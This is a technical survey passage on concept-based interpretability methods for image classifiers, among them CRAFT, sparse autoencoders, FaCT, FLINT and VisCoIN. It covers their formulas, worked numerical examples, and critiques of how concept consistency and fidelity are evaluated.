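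$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ denotes the other multipliers. If the score were $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. They would be the same for $-3M_1 + M_2$, so a high index shows that a concept matters but not whether it counts for or against the class.

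The main advantage of working class by class is short results. A reader who wants to know about chain saws gets six concepts, all from pictures of chain saws. Random masking is also practical with so few concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed Sobol indices for a dictionary with thousands of entries, they needed more than 32,000 passes through the network per image, even with an eighth of CRAFT's usual number of samples. Researchers still present concepts class by class. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) lists named concepts for individual ImageNet classes, such as "Bell Tower" for Church and "Stage Lighting" for Electric Guitar.

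### Two floors with no connection

Concept lists made separately for each class are less useful for comparing classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CRAFT to explain both the Basketball and the Volleyball logit for a photograph of a basketball game. Each list contained a concept that looked like the floor of a sports hall. CRAFT had found the two concepts in separate factorisations and did not link them, so its output could not show whether the network used the same internal pattern for both sports.

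A user could measure the angle between the two floor directions, since both lie in the same activation space. A small angle would suggest a common pattern. The amounts of "floor" in a crop would still not be comparable, because each depends on which other concepts are available to account for the same activations. In their own FaCT model, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found ball and jersey concepts that contributed to both logits. But they ran FaCT and CRAFT on different networks, so the comparison shows what each method can express, not how the two would describe the same classifier.

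*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It takes the concepts of one target class and measures how strongly they favour that class over a chosen alternative. Its tests cover 12 target classes, with alternatives ranging from close relatives, such as English foxhound for beagle, to distant classes. The method helps explain why a network predicted one class rather than another, but all the concepts come from the target class, so it has no concept for a pattern that appears only in pictures of the alternative.

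Concept lists for single classes are short, but together they can be almost as large as a shared dictionary. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues extracted 16 CRAFT concepts for each ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total, while their own largest shared dictionary has 16,384 entries.

CRAFT could in principle factorise crops from every class at once, but it uses far fewer concepts than the layer has channels. This limit is reasonable for a single class, such as chain saws, but very restrictive for a thousand classes, which may need a dictionary with more concepts than channels.

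### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder provides such a dictionary. It has an encoder, which turns a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list of concept activations $z$, and a decoder, which tries to recover $x$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by $z$, plus the constant $b_{dec}$. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), $x$ has 768 numbers that describe one image patch, and the dictionary has 8,192 entries.

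With more entries than channels, an autoencoder could reproduce the activations perfectly without isolating any pattern. It therefore needs a limit on how many entries it uses at once. One option is an $\ell_1$ penalty, as in FLINT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain, and the number of active entries varies. The TopK rule instead keeps the $k$ largest values in $z$ and sets the rest to zero. If $k = 2$ and the encoder returns (0.1, 2.0, 0.7, 1.4, 0), the decoder receives (0, 2.0, 0, 1.4, 0). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats both approaches as versions of sparse coding, which assumes that every data point is a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

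Researchers usually train one autoencoder on activations from images of all classes. The loss doesn't use class labels, and the same weights process every vector. If wheels add roughly the same direction to the activations of cars, lorries and school buses, a single dictionary entry reduces the reconstruction error for all three classes, and separate entries would take up space without reducing it further. Two entries would work better if the network represented the wheels of cars and lorries quite differently. Whether classes share an entry therefore depends mostly on how similarly the classifier represents the pattern in each class, though a larger dictionary has more room for separate versions of it.

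This is an advantage over FLINT, but an autoencoder can also learn class-specific entries, especially near the output. Duplicate concepts are also possible. ACE once returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean for one class, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treated them differently.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a single dictionary of concepts shared by several models. To see which entries affect a prediction, its authors trained a single linear layer per model to classify ImageNet images, fed that layer the autoencoder's reconstruction, and ranked the entries by their contribution to the correct class's logit. Keeping only some of the entries could give a higher logit than keeping all of them, presumably because some of the others lowered it.

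Low reconstruction error and few active entries do not guarantee that an entry has a recognisable meaning. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that, of the measures they examined, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. An untrained autoencoder's dictionary could score well on the others.

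### Names from a vocabulary

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to automate the naming of thousands of dictionary entries that would otherwise be named by hand. CLIP turns each image and each text into a vector, and its training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, using a large collection of captioned pictures but ignoring the captions. Each dictionary entry $p_c$ is a direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and texts, so it can be compared directly with words. Rao and colleagues computed CLIP's vector $\mathcal{T}(v)$ for each of the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave every entry the closest one as its name:

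$$s_c = \arg\max_{v} \cos\!\big(p_c, \mathcal{T}(v)\big)$$

They then trained a linear classifier on the concept activations, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. In one example, the concepts "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" led to the prediction "ball pit". They used the same dictionary for separate classifiers on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a dataset of scene images. Classes from different datasets can therefore share a concept. The images that most strongly activated the concept "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species.

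Like FLINT's interpreter, Discover-then-Name ends in a linear layer with fixed weights, but it builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. It automatically names each dictionary entry with the nearest word in the vocabulary, even when no word fits. Rao and colleagues found that names were less accurate when the match was weak, so each name should be reported with its cosine similarity.

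Other naming tools have similar problems. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used one to name six of their own concepts and picked the best of three suggestions for each. Their concept for limbs was still named "flexible".

The number of active concepts also affects how readable such a classifier is. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each dataset and then chooses how many concepts to use for each image, with a minimum of 650. The full list may describe the image vector accurately, but it is too long to be a readable explanation.

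### An autoencoder inside the classifier

An autoencoder attached to a finished classifier describes its activations, but the classifier still uses the original activations to make predictions. Anything missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction can therefore affect the output without appearing in the explanation. FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces), which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues presented in October 2025, avoids this by placing the autoencoder inside the classifier. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so all the information they use has passed through the concepts.

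The remaining problem is to divide a logit among the concepts. An ordinary layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. The bias $b$ adds the same amount for every input, and no part of the input accounts for it. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no bias. A B-cos layer scales each row $w$ of its weight matrix to length 1 and computes

$$(w \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(w, x) \rvert^{B-1}$$

The cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights, and $B$ is a constant greater than 1. With $B = 2$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as $w$, so the output is 5. The input (5, 0) is just as long, but its dot product with $w$ is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Training therefore favours weights that line up with patterns in the input, which makes the weights easier to display.

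For any input, the cosine factor is a number. Multiplying the weights by it gives a matrix $\tilde{W}(x)$, and the layer's output is $\tilde{W}(x)\,x$. A stack of such layers is equivalent to the product of their matrices, which is a single matrix. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call such a network dynamic-linear. It computes a weighted sum for each image, with weights that change from one image to the next.

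The autoencoder has no biases either. At each position $(i, j)$ in a layer's grid of activations $F$, it computes the concept activations $U$ and the reconstruction $\breve{F}$:

$$U = \mathrm{ReLU}(W F), \qquad \breve{F} = V U$$

It also applies the TopK rule at every position. ReLU and TopK both multiply each value by 1 or 0, so they fit the same scheme.

### How the sums work

The derivation for the logit of class $c$ has three steps. The layers after the autoencoder are dynamic-linear, so the logit is a weighted sum of the reconstructed activations. The reconstruction is itself a weighted sum of dictionary entries, so we can replace $\breve{F}$ with $VU$. Grouping the terms by concept then gives

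$$L_c = \tilde{W}_c(\breve{F})\,\breve{F} = \tilde{W}_c(\breve{F})\,V U = \sum_k \underbrace{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{w}^{\,c}_{ijk}\, U_{ijk}}_{\text{contribution of concept } k}$$

The same reasoning, applied to the layers before the autoencoder, traces a concept's activation back to the pixels. The encoder is a weighted sum of the activations $F$, and $F$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values $I_p$. Therefore

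$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ijk} = \sum_p a^k_p\, I_p$$

where $a^k_p$ is the combined weight of pixel $p$ for concept $k$ on this image. If the encoder had a bias of 0.5, half a unit of activation would belong to no pixel.

A made-up image with three pixels shows both sums. The pixels have the values 2, 1 and 1. On this image, the early layers produce two activations: the left pixel plus the right one, and twice the middle pixel plus the right one. Both equal 3. The dictionary has three concepts. "Wheel" equals the first activation, "window" is half the second, and "fur" is half the second minus the first. Fur comes to −1.5, which ReLU replaces with zero. The pixel contributions are:

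| Concept | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The decoder has the entries (1, 0) for wheel and (0, 1.8) for window, so it returns (3, 2.7) where the original activations were (3, 3). Suppose the later layers compute the Car logit as the sum of the two numbers, and the Truck logit as 1.2 times the first plus 0.5 times the second:

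| Class | Wheel contribution | Window contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Truck | 3.6 | 1.35 | 4.95 |

Both logits use the same concepts, so we can also split the difference between them by concept. Car's logit is 0.75 higher than Truck's because window contributes 1.35 more to Car, while wheel contributes 0.6 more to Truck. The reconstruction error does not affect the explanation's accuracy, since the later layers never receive the missing 0.3.

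The weights in this example are specific to one image, so the same amount of "wheel" can contribute more to one car than to another, as in SENN. This makes class averages harder to interpret than in FLINT.

The sums also do not predict the effect of removing a concept. In the earlier B-cos example with input (3, 4), the two numbers contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. Changing the 4 to 0 leaves an output of 1.08, not the 1.8 that the first number contributed before, because the input now points in a different direction and the cosine factor falls to 0.6. The contributions add up exactly to the logit the network computed, but only an intervention can measure the effect of a removal. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran deletion tests.

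A FaCT model can have autoencoders at two depths, in which case the activation of a late concept divides into contributions from earlier concepts in the same way as a logit. In one example, a curve concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later wheel concept. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) connects concepts across layers in a graph and uses it to explain why a network treats some classes as similar. Several kinds of bird share concepts such as "round head" and "bird torso", while red plumage distinguishes the house finch. A lower-layer concept for red was crucial for the house finch class even though red covered little of the image.

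### Size, accuracy and side effects

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet and left their weights unchanged. They used two convolutional designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They trained a separate autoencoder for each chosen layer, with either 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which usually 8, 16 or 32 were active at each position.

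The researchers took training vectors from images of all classes, sampling more heavily within each image at positions that contributed strongly to the prediction. The dictionary therefore favours patterns the network used, even though the autoencoder's loss contains no class scores.

The limit on active concepts applies to each position, so a whole image can have many more. With 16 concepts per position on a 7 × 7 grid, up to 784 different concepts could be active. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that far fewer accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to a logit. A short FaCT explanation therefore contains only some of the terms in an exact sum, and it should include how much of the logit they cover.

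Inserting an autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points for each of the selected models. On CUB-200, the loss was below one point at the later two of the three layers tested. A DenseNet took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without an autoencoder and 108 to 112 seconds with one. These figures compare FaCT with the B-cos network it came from. A company that uses an ordinary ResNet cannot get exact sums for it by adding an autoencoder. It would have to switch to a B-cos version and check that the new network's predictions are acceptable.

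Without biases, some concepts responded to every image the researchers examined, and removing a few of them at an early layer made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these always-on concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. The aircraft autoencoder avoids this because it is trained on activations with the average already subtracted. FaCT can't do that without adding a constant that belongs to no concept. When several trained dictionaries performed about equally well, the researchers chose the one with fewer always-on concepts and fewer that never responded.

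FaCT also acknowledges that a concept can be hard to understand even when its contribution is exact. People gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and it is unclear whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate. The paper suggests training the classifier and dictionary together, with a term that rewards interpretable concepts. That might help, but the classifier would then adapt to the explanation, as it does in FLINT.

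### Measuring how widely classes share a concept

A common dictionary allows classes to share concepts, but we still need to measure how many they share. For this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use concept-label entropy, a measure from earlier work on autoencoders. They add up a concept's activations over all images with label $l$ and divide by its total over the dataset. This gives the proportion $p_k(l)$ for each label, and the entropy is

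$$H_k = -\sum_{l} p_k(l) \log p_k(l)$$

A concept that responds to only one class has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to all 1,000 ImageNet classes has an entropy of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. For a concept that divides its activation equally between two classes,

$$H_k = -(0.5 \log 0.5 + 0.5 \log 0.5) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

If the division were 90% to 10%, the entropy would be only 0.33. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally active classes, which is easier to interpret. This number is 2 for an equal division between two classes and about 1.4 for the 90% to 10% division.

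In the DenseNet and the vision transformer, FaCT's concepts covered a wide range of entropies, even close to the output. A "fox head" concept responded to two classes, while "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" appeared in many. In the DenseNet, an earlier layer had a larger proportion of widely shared concepts. This fits the results for FLINT, whose attributes became exclusive to single classes when the interpreter used the last block of a ResNet.

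High entropy can have less interesting causes. A concept that is always active scores close to the maximum if its activation is similar across classes, and so does a detector that responds to unrelated things in every class. Entropy also depends on how finely the dataset divides objects into classes. ImageNet has well over a hundred classes for dog breeds, so a concept for dogs' faces can have an entropy of nearly 5 without responding to any other animal. A wheel concept that responds equally to one class of car and one of lorry scores only 0.69, although it covers a greater variety of objects.

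The measure also uses activations rather than contributions. The concept "white shirt" may activate on photographs of many musical instruments and sports without affecting most of those classes' logits. FaCT provides the contributions needed for a stricter version, which would replace each activation in the formula with the concept's positive contribution to the predicted class and group the images by prediction instead of by label.

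## Comparing pictures of a concept across images

Researchers cannot use entropy to tell a wheel detector from one that responds to something different in every class, so they also look at pictures of what each detector responds to. FLINT makes these pictures first for a whole class and then for a single test image, so that a viewer can compare the two.

### From three training images to a test image

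Parekh and colleagues start with a class and an attribute relevant to it, such as Coat and attribute 24, and take the three training images of that class that activate the attribute most. These images narrow down what the attribute detects. For example, they show sandals with heels for one FashionMNIST attribute and white dogs for one CIFAR-10 attribute. But they don't show which part of the sandal or the dog matters.

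The next step is activation maximisation, which changes the pixels of an image until the attribute responds strongly. For attribute $j$, an optimiser looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\lambda_\phi\, \phi_j(x) \;-\; \lambda_{tv}\, TV(x) \;-\; \lambda_{bo}\, Bo(x)$$

The first term is the attribute's activation. $TV$ is the total variation, which grows when neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it reduces speckle. $Bo$ penalises pixel values outside a permitted range. The three weights are 2, 6 and 10 on the greyscale datasets, and 2, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10.

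FLINT starts activation maximisation from a dimmed copy of each of the three images rather than random noise. It multiplies every pixel value by 0.3 on the greyscale datasets and by 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The search is easier because the pattern is already weakly present, and the dimming leaves the optimiser room to strengthen the parts that raise the activation. The optimiser takes 300 steps, with a step size that starts at 0.05 and halves every 50 steps.

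The optimised pictures were more specific than the photographs. On the sandals, the attribute responded mainly to the thin diagonal stroke of the heel with empty space around it. On the white dogs, the area around the eyes and nose was enhanced most.

For a test image, the user runs the same optimisation once for each relevant attribute, starting from a dimmed copy of the image. If the enhanced pattern looks like the one in the training images, the user can give it the same name. Parekh and colleagues report that the two kinds of picture generally agree.

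### Sleeves, wheels and ears

Attribute 24 on FashionMNIST is the clearest case. The optimised pictures for Pullover, Coat and Shirt all emphasise long sleeves, and so do the optimised pictures for the test images Parekh and colleagues chose to show. The three garments have similar shapes, so a detector that relies on the position of a sleeve would work for all of them.

Attribute 29 on CIFAR-10, called "wheels" for short, also responds to parts of the vehicle's upper body. If a wall hid a truck's wheels, the attribute might still respond to the cab, and the explanation would then mention wheels that aren't visible in the image.

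Attribute 5 on QuickDraw is harder to interpret. It responds to the ears and mouths of dogs and the manes of lions. Parekh and colleagues also examined it with guided backpropagation, a heat-map method, and concluded that the attribute mainly detects curves similar to a dog's ears.

A person who thinks in parts of animals would count ears and manes as two concepts, but they form one concept in the interpreter, a particular kind of curve, because its linear layer receives a single number for both.

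The pictures do not show whether the curve detector responds to such a curve anywhere or only when it is part of an animal's head. Adding the curve to a drawing of a bunch of grapes, another QuickDraw class, would help to tell which. Without such a test, a cautious label would describe the stroke and list what it depicts in each class, for example "ear-shaped curves (ears on dogs, mane on lions)".

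### How far the pictures can be trusted

In the test images that show attributes 24 and 29 detecting the same part, the attribute's relevance is always above 0.8, meaning its contribution was more than four fifths of the largest one on that image. These examples don't cover attributes with a lower relevance, such as 0.3, which an explanation would also include at the threshold of 0.2 that Parekh and colleagues use for their counts. Another set of examples contains only correct predictions from both networks, although people often want an explanation because a prediction was wrong.

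The training images are an even more selective sample. The three on display are the most extreme of the 8,000 in each QuickDraw class, or about one in 2,700, so they are little evidence of what a moderate activation means. Three images would be too few even if chosen at random. If an attribute responded to something other than what its name describes on 60% of a class's images, three random images would still all match the name about 6% of the time.

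FLINT also selects these images by their true class, so a shirt that the classifier mistakes for a coat affects the attribute's relevance to Coat but cannot appear among the pictures for Coat.

Another problem is that the optimisation starts from the image it is supposed to explain. A dimmed coat already contains dim sleeves, and traces of them may remain whatever the attribute detects. The optimiser also makes changes that raise the activation, which may differ from what caused it in the original. Suppose an attribute responds to sleeves and, more weakly, to the line where a coat opens. If a coat's sleeves are folded behind it, the line alone may have caused the response. The optimiser could still add sleeve edges at the sides because they raise the activation further, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the attribute had responded to sleeves in the original image.

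It makes sense to start from the image, because a picture grown from noise would not show where the pattern lies in this particular coat. But the result needs a comparison, such as a picture made by optimising a different attribute from the same starting image. If the two pictures hardly differ, they mostly show the starting image. Parekh and colleagues print pictures for the three most relevant attributes of each test image, so readers can make this comparison for a few cases. Starting from a copy of the coat with the sleeves erased would be a stricter check.

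Optimised pictures can also fail to show differences between attributes. Two QuickDraw attributes strongly relevant to Cat both seemed to detect the face and ears. Parekh and colleagues set each attribute to zero and compared the decoder's drawing with the original reconstruction. The changes suggested that one attribute was more responsible for the left ear and the other for the right. A third attribute detected blotted textures, but its activation also gave the decoder some information about whether the head was towards the right of the picture. Parekh and colleagues warn that this comparison may not always help, because the attributes can be entangled.

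Without the reconstruction loss, most attributes lacked a common pattern in the optimised pictures too, which gives some reason to trust visual inspection. The procedure does not make every detector look consistent, and people can tell when one isn't. But the researchers gave no count and knew which model they were looking at. The evidence would be more convincing if someone judged a mix of attributes from both versions without knowing where each came from.

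In a stronger test of attribute 24, the researcher would fix the name, the rule for a match and the method of choosing images before anyone saw a picture. The researcher could divide the test images of pullovers, coats and shirts into three bands by activation and draw 20 images per class at random from each band, for a total of 180. One band should contain images with no activation, to reveal sleeves that the attribute had missed. The researcher would then report the share of matches in each band and show the failures.

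Such a test might find that the name is accurate at high activations but unreliable below a certain level, in which case an explanation could omit the name below that level. Finding no exceptions is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If 5% or more of images were exceptions, the chance of finding none in sixty random images would be less than 5%.

### Heat maps for one channel at a time

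Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used to explain the Northern Flicker prediction, marks pixels already in the image instead of drawing new ones. It passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed. To make a heat map for one channel, it masks the others, so only the relevance that flowed through that channel reaches the pixels.

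The method also picks a set of reference images, typically eight, to show what the channel detects in general. It can choose them by relevance instead of activation, to show cases where the channel mattered. The user can make a heat map for the same channel on each reference image and on the test image. If the maps mark a red stripe on every reference bird and on the bird in the test image, the shared label has some support. But the reference images are still extreme cases, and the user has to work out what the marked regions have in common.

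The number of channels is a practical obstacle. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, estimate that ResNet-34, a medium-sized convolutional network, would yield about 8,000 heat maps for a single image. To save time, they first discard the maps with the least total relevance. They then reduce the rest to ten by non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique CRAFT applies to activations.

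The ten maps for one bird can't be compared pixel by pixel with those for another, because the birds may face in different directions. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore describe each map by its similarity to the original channel maps of the same image. With three channels, for example, a map that covers a white wing patch might have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in one photograph, and a map in a second photograph might have 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These lists are close even if the wings are in different places, so a clustering algorithm can group the two maps together. In their experiments, clustering produced at most seven groups per class.

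This concisely links one bird to its species, but it is weak evidence that a concept keeps its meaning. The comparison assumes that each channel responds to the same thing in both photographs, which is what needs testing. The algorithm also removes maps that fit no group as outliers, and some of those may be failures that a consistency check should count. Because it forms groups only within a class, it does not link a wing patch on one species to the same patch on another.

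In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) cut many images into patches, record which patch activates each channel most, and group channels whose strongest patches are usually in the same places. To see what a group detects, they cover part of an image and measure how this changes the image's relation to the other images, so the explanation of one image draws on the whole collection. However, channels that respond in the same place may respond to different things, such as the colour and the outline of a dog's muzzle.

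### Averages over chosen images

*Visual-TCAV* links the two levels for concepts that the user supplies as example images. It computes a direction for the concept by subtracting the average activations of random images from those of the examples. Averaging this direction over all positions leaves one weight per channel, $p_i$. For a new photograph with channels $F_i$, the concept map is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

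The map has high values where the channels associated with the concept are active. The method rescales it so that values typical of strong responses in the example images become 1 and values typical of the random images become 0. If the map for "spotted" highlights the grass behind a dalmatian, the user can see that the method has learned something other than spots from the examples.

The method uses integrated gradients to check whether the concept affected the prediction, which the map alone does not show. Integrated gradients raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and divides the resulting change in the logit among them. The method keeps only the positive contributions, rescales them, multiplies them by the channel weights and the concept map, and adds them up. Suppose two channels have weights of 1 and 0.5, and the map is 1 on the left half of a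 picture and 0 on the right. If the channels' rescaled contributions on the left are 0.3 and 0.2, the concept's attribution is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, whatever they contribute on the right.

The global explanation is the average of this number over images of a class, usually 200. The choice of images affects what the average means. For stripes on zebras, any image of a zebra is suitable. For church pews, the researchers used only church interiors, and for steeples only exteriors, so that the result would not depend on how often the concept appears. The average then measures how much pews matter in images that contain them, whereas FLINT's average also includes images on which the attribute is inactive. Both averages are useful, but someone comparing the two methods could mistake a difference in the choice of images for a difference between networks.

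A controlled experiment tested whether the attributions were right. The researchers trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and varied the share of images carrying a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z from 0% to 100% across the networks. They then tested each network on images with the wrong letter, where a drop in accuracy would mean that the network relied on the letter. For cucumbers, accuracy fell quickly as the share of tagged training images rose, and the attributions for the cucumber and the T closely followed this change. In the network trained only on tagged pictures, the Z received almost no attribution. This was correct, because that network ignored the Z and classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra.

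The concept maps changed too. In a network trained without letters, they located the animals and objects but not the letters. In one trained with letters on every image, they located the T and the C but located the objects poorly. So the maps depend on what a network has learned, not only on where the concept is in the picture. But each letter was a simple shape on a square of fixed colour. Sleeves and manes vary much more, and the experiment did not test whether a map means the same thing across that kind of variation.

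### Editing images with a generator

FLINT's optimised pictures become hard to read on larger photographs. In an example from Parekh and colleagues' 2024 work on VisCoIN, the optimised pictures for a yellow-head attribute contain repeated patterns that most viewers would struggle to name. They also compared each method's pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. For birds, the distance was 26.6 for FLINT and 11.7 for VisCoIN. For cars, it was 45.7 for FLINT and 8 for VisCoIN.

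VisCoIN draws its pictures with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. The main experiments used a generator named StyleGAN2-ADA, with a separate version for faces, birds and cars. The researchers kept the generator $G$ fixed and trained a small network, the concept translator $\Omega$, to convert concept activations into its latent vectors:

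$$\tilde{x} = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$$

The training loss favours a reconstruction $\tilde{x}$ that looks like the original and that the classifier assigns to the same class. To see what a concept does, the user multiplies its activation by a factor, leaves the other activations unchanged and reconstructs the image. A factor of 0 removes the concept and a factor of 4 exaggerates it. The researchers found factors up to 3 or 4 reliable.

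Applying a factor of 4 to one concept relevant to the Bronzed Cowbird enlarged the bird's red eye. The same edit works on training and test images, so a viewer can compare its effects on both. The researchers report that two concepts looked the same on a bird from the test set as they had on the training images.

However, realistic pictures can be misleading, because a generator fills in plausible detail and leaves out features it can't draw. StyleGAN also uses 14 latent vectors per image here, and five of them come from a supplementary output outside the concept dictionary, which the researchers added to improve the reconstructions. The explanation therefore omits part of what makes the pictures recognisable.

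To measure whether edits are consistent, Parekh and colleagues did the following for each concept:

1. They took the 100 training images with the highest activation from the classes to which the concept is most relevant.
2. They generated two versions of each image, one with the concept's activation at zero and one with it at twice the highest value among the 100.
3. They ran both versions through the original classifier, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the versions apart.
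4. They repeated the first two steps with test images and measured how often the linear classifier was right.

Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the average percentage over all concepts and the results for three times the highest activation.

| Images | FLINT, twice | VisCoIN, twice | FLINT, three times | VisCoIN, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 82.6 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 90.9 |
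| Birds (CUB-200) | 72.6 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 93.4 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 70.0 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 91.6 |

VisCoIN's scores also varied less between concepts. On birds, their standard deviation at twice the highest activation was 8.4 points, compared with 18 for FLINT. FLAEM, a third method that learns concepts without labels, scored between 54.9% and 57%.

The gap between FLINT and VisCoIN may come more from the quality of the generated images than from the concepts. FLINT's images came from its own decoder, which blurs large photographs. On FashionMNIST, where an ordinary decoder produces good enough images, FLINT scored 96.2% and VisCoIN 94.3%.

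A high score doesn't show that a concept is a single feature either. With another generator, ProgressiveGAN, consistency on faces rose from 85.5% to 93.8%, but one of its concepts changed both the smile and hair length. A linear classifier can easily recognise an edit that always makes the same two changes. Parekh and colleagues suggest that ProgressiveGAN's high score may reflect stronger edits. They preferred StyleGAN because its reconstructions were closer to the originals.

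The test also shows only how changing a concept's activation changes the picture, whereas an explanation depends on what in the picture caused the activation. The translator usually consists of linear layers, so raising a concept's activation always moves the latent vector in the same direction, whatever caused the original response. A detector that responded to sleeves on pullovers and to front openings on coats could therefore still produce a uniform edit. Training makes such a detector less likely, because a concept with two meanings makes images harder to reconstruct, but doesn't rule it out. The test images are again those with the highest activations, and the edits push the activations beyond any in that set.

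Parekh and colleagues also checked what the edits changed in images of birds. They trained a network to predict 312 labelled bird features and applied it to pairs of generated images, one with the concept at zero and one with it at three times its highest activation. For each concept, they found the feature whose predicted probability most often rose by more than 0.1. On average, this feature rose by that much on 64.4% of the images for VisCoIN and 39.6% for FLINT. With a threshold of 0.2, the figures were 41.7% and 18.8%. Some agreement is likely by chance because they picked the best of 312 features after the fact, so a control with random edits would help show how much of the 64.4% is due to the concept.

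## Whether decisions depend on the concepts

A concept can look the same in every picture and still not affect the classifier's decision, because the hidden layers contain information that the final layers may not use. For example, a clothing classifier's hidden layers might encode that a garment lies slightly left of centre, although position has nothing to do with the class.

FLINT can have this problem because only its interpreter, not its classifier, uses the attributes to make predictions. The weakest test of whether the classifier's decisions depend on the attributes compares the two networks' predictions, and the strongest removes a concept from the activations the classifier uses.

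### Agreement on the label

Fidelity is the share of images on which the interpreter predicts the same class as the classifier. Parekh and colleagues compared FLINT's fidelity with that of two other explanation methods, LIME and VIBI. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. VIBI learns to pick out a few patches of an image and predict the classifier's answer from them. The table gives fidelity in per cent. In the last two columns, the classifier already existed and was not changed.

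| Images | LIME | VIBI | FLINT | VIBI, existing classifier | FLINT, existing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 67.3 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 65.5 | 93.2 | 64.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw | 76.3 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 78.0 | 90.5 |

The comparison is uneven, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. LIME and VIBI treat the classifier as a black box and work only from images and outputs, while FLINT's interpreter starts from hidden layers, where most of the recognition has already happened. The settings also limited the other two methods. VIBI could use only 20 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, less than a third of a CIFAR-10 image, and LIME only 40 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, less than a sixth. FLINT keeps most of its lead when the classifier is fixed, so joint training explains little of that lead.

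Part of any fidelity figure comes from accuracy, because two networks that are both right must agree. On MNIST, the classifier is right 98.9% of the time and the interpreter 98.3%. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on about 97% of images, so the measured fidelity of 98.7% is hardly informative. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 71%, far below the measured fidelity of 93.2%. A fairer baseline would be the classifier's agreement with a second classifier trained separately, since networks tend to fail on the same difficult images.

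Even perfect agreement would not show that the interpreter and the classifier rely on the same features. A classifier might recognise coats by their front opening and an interpreter by their sleeves, and they would agree on every coat that has both. *UFO* (2023) describes three standards of faithfulness. The strictest requires the explanation to reproduce all the classifier's scores on every possible image. A middle standard requires this only on a chosen set of images. The most lenient, which corresponds to fidelity, requires only the same predicted class.

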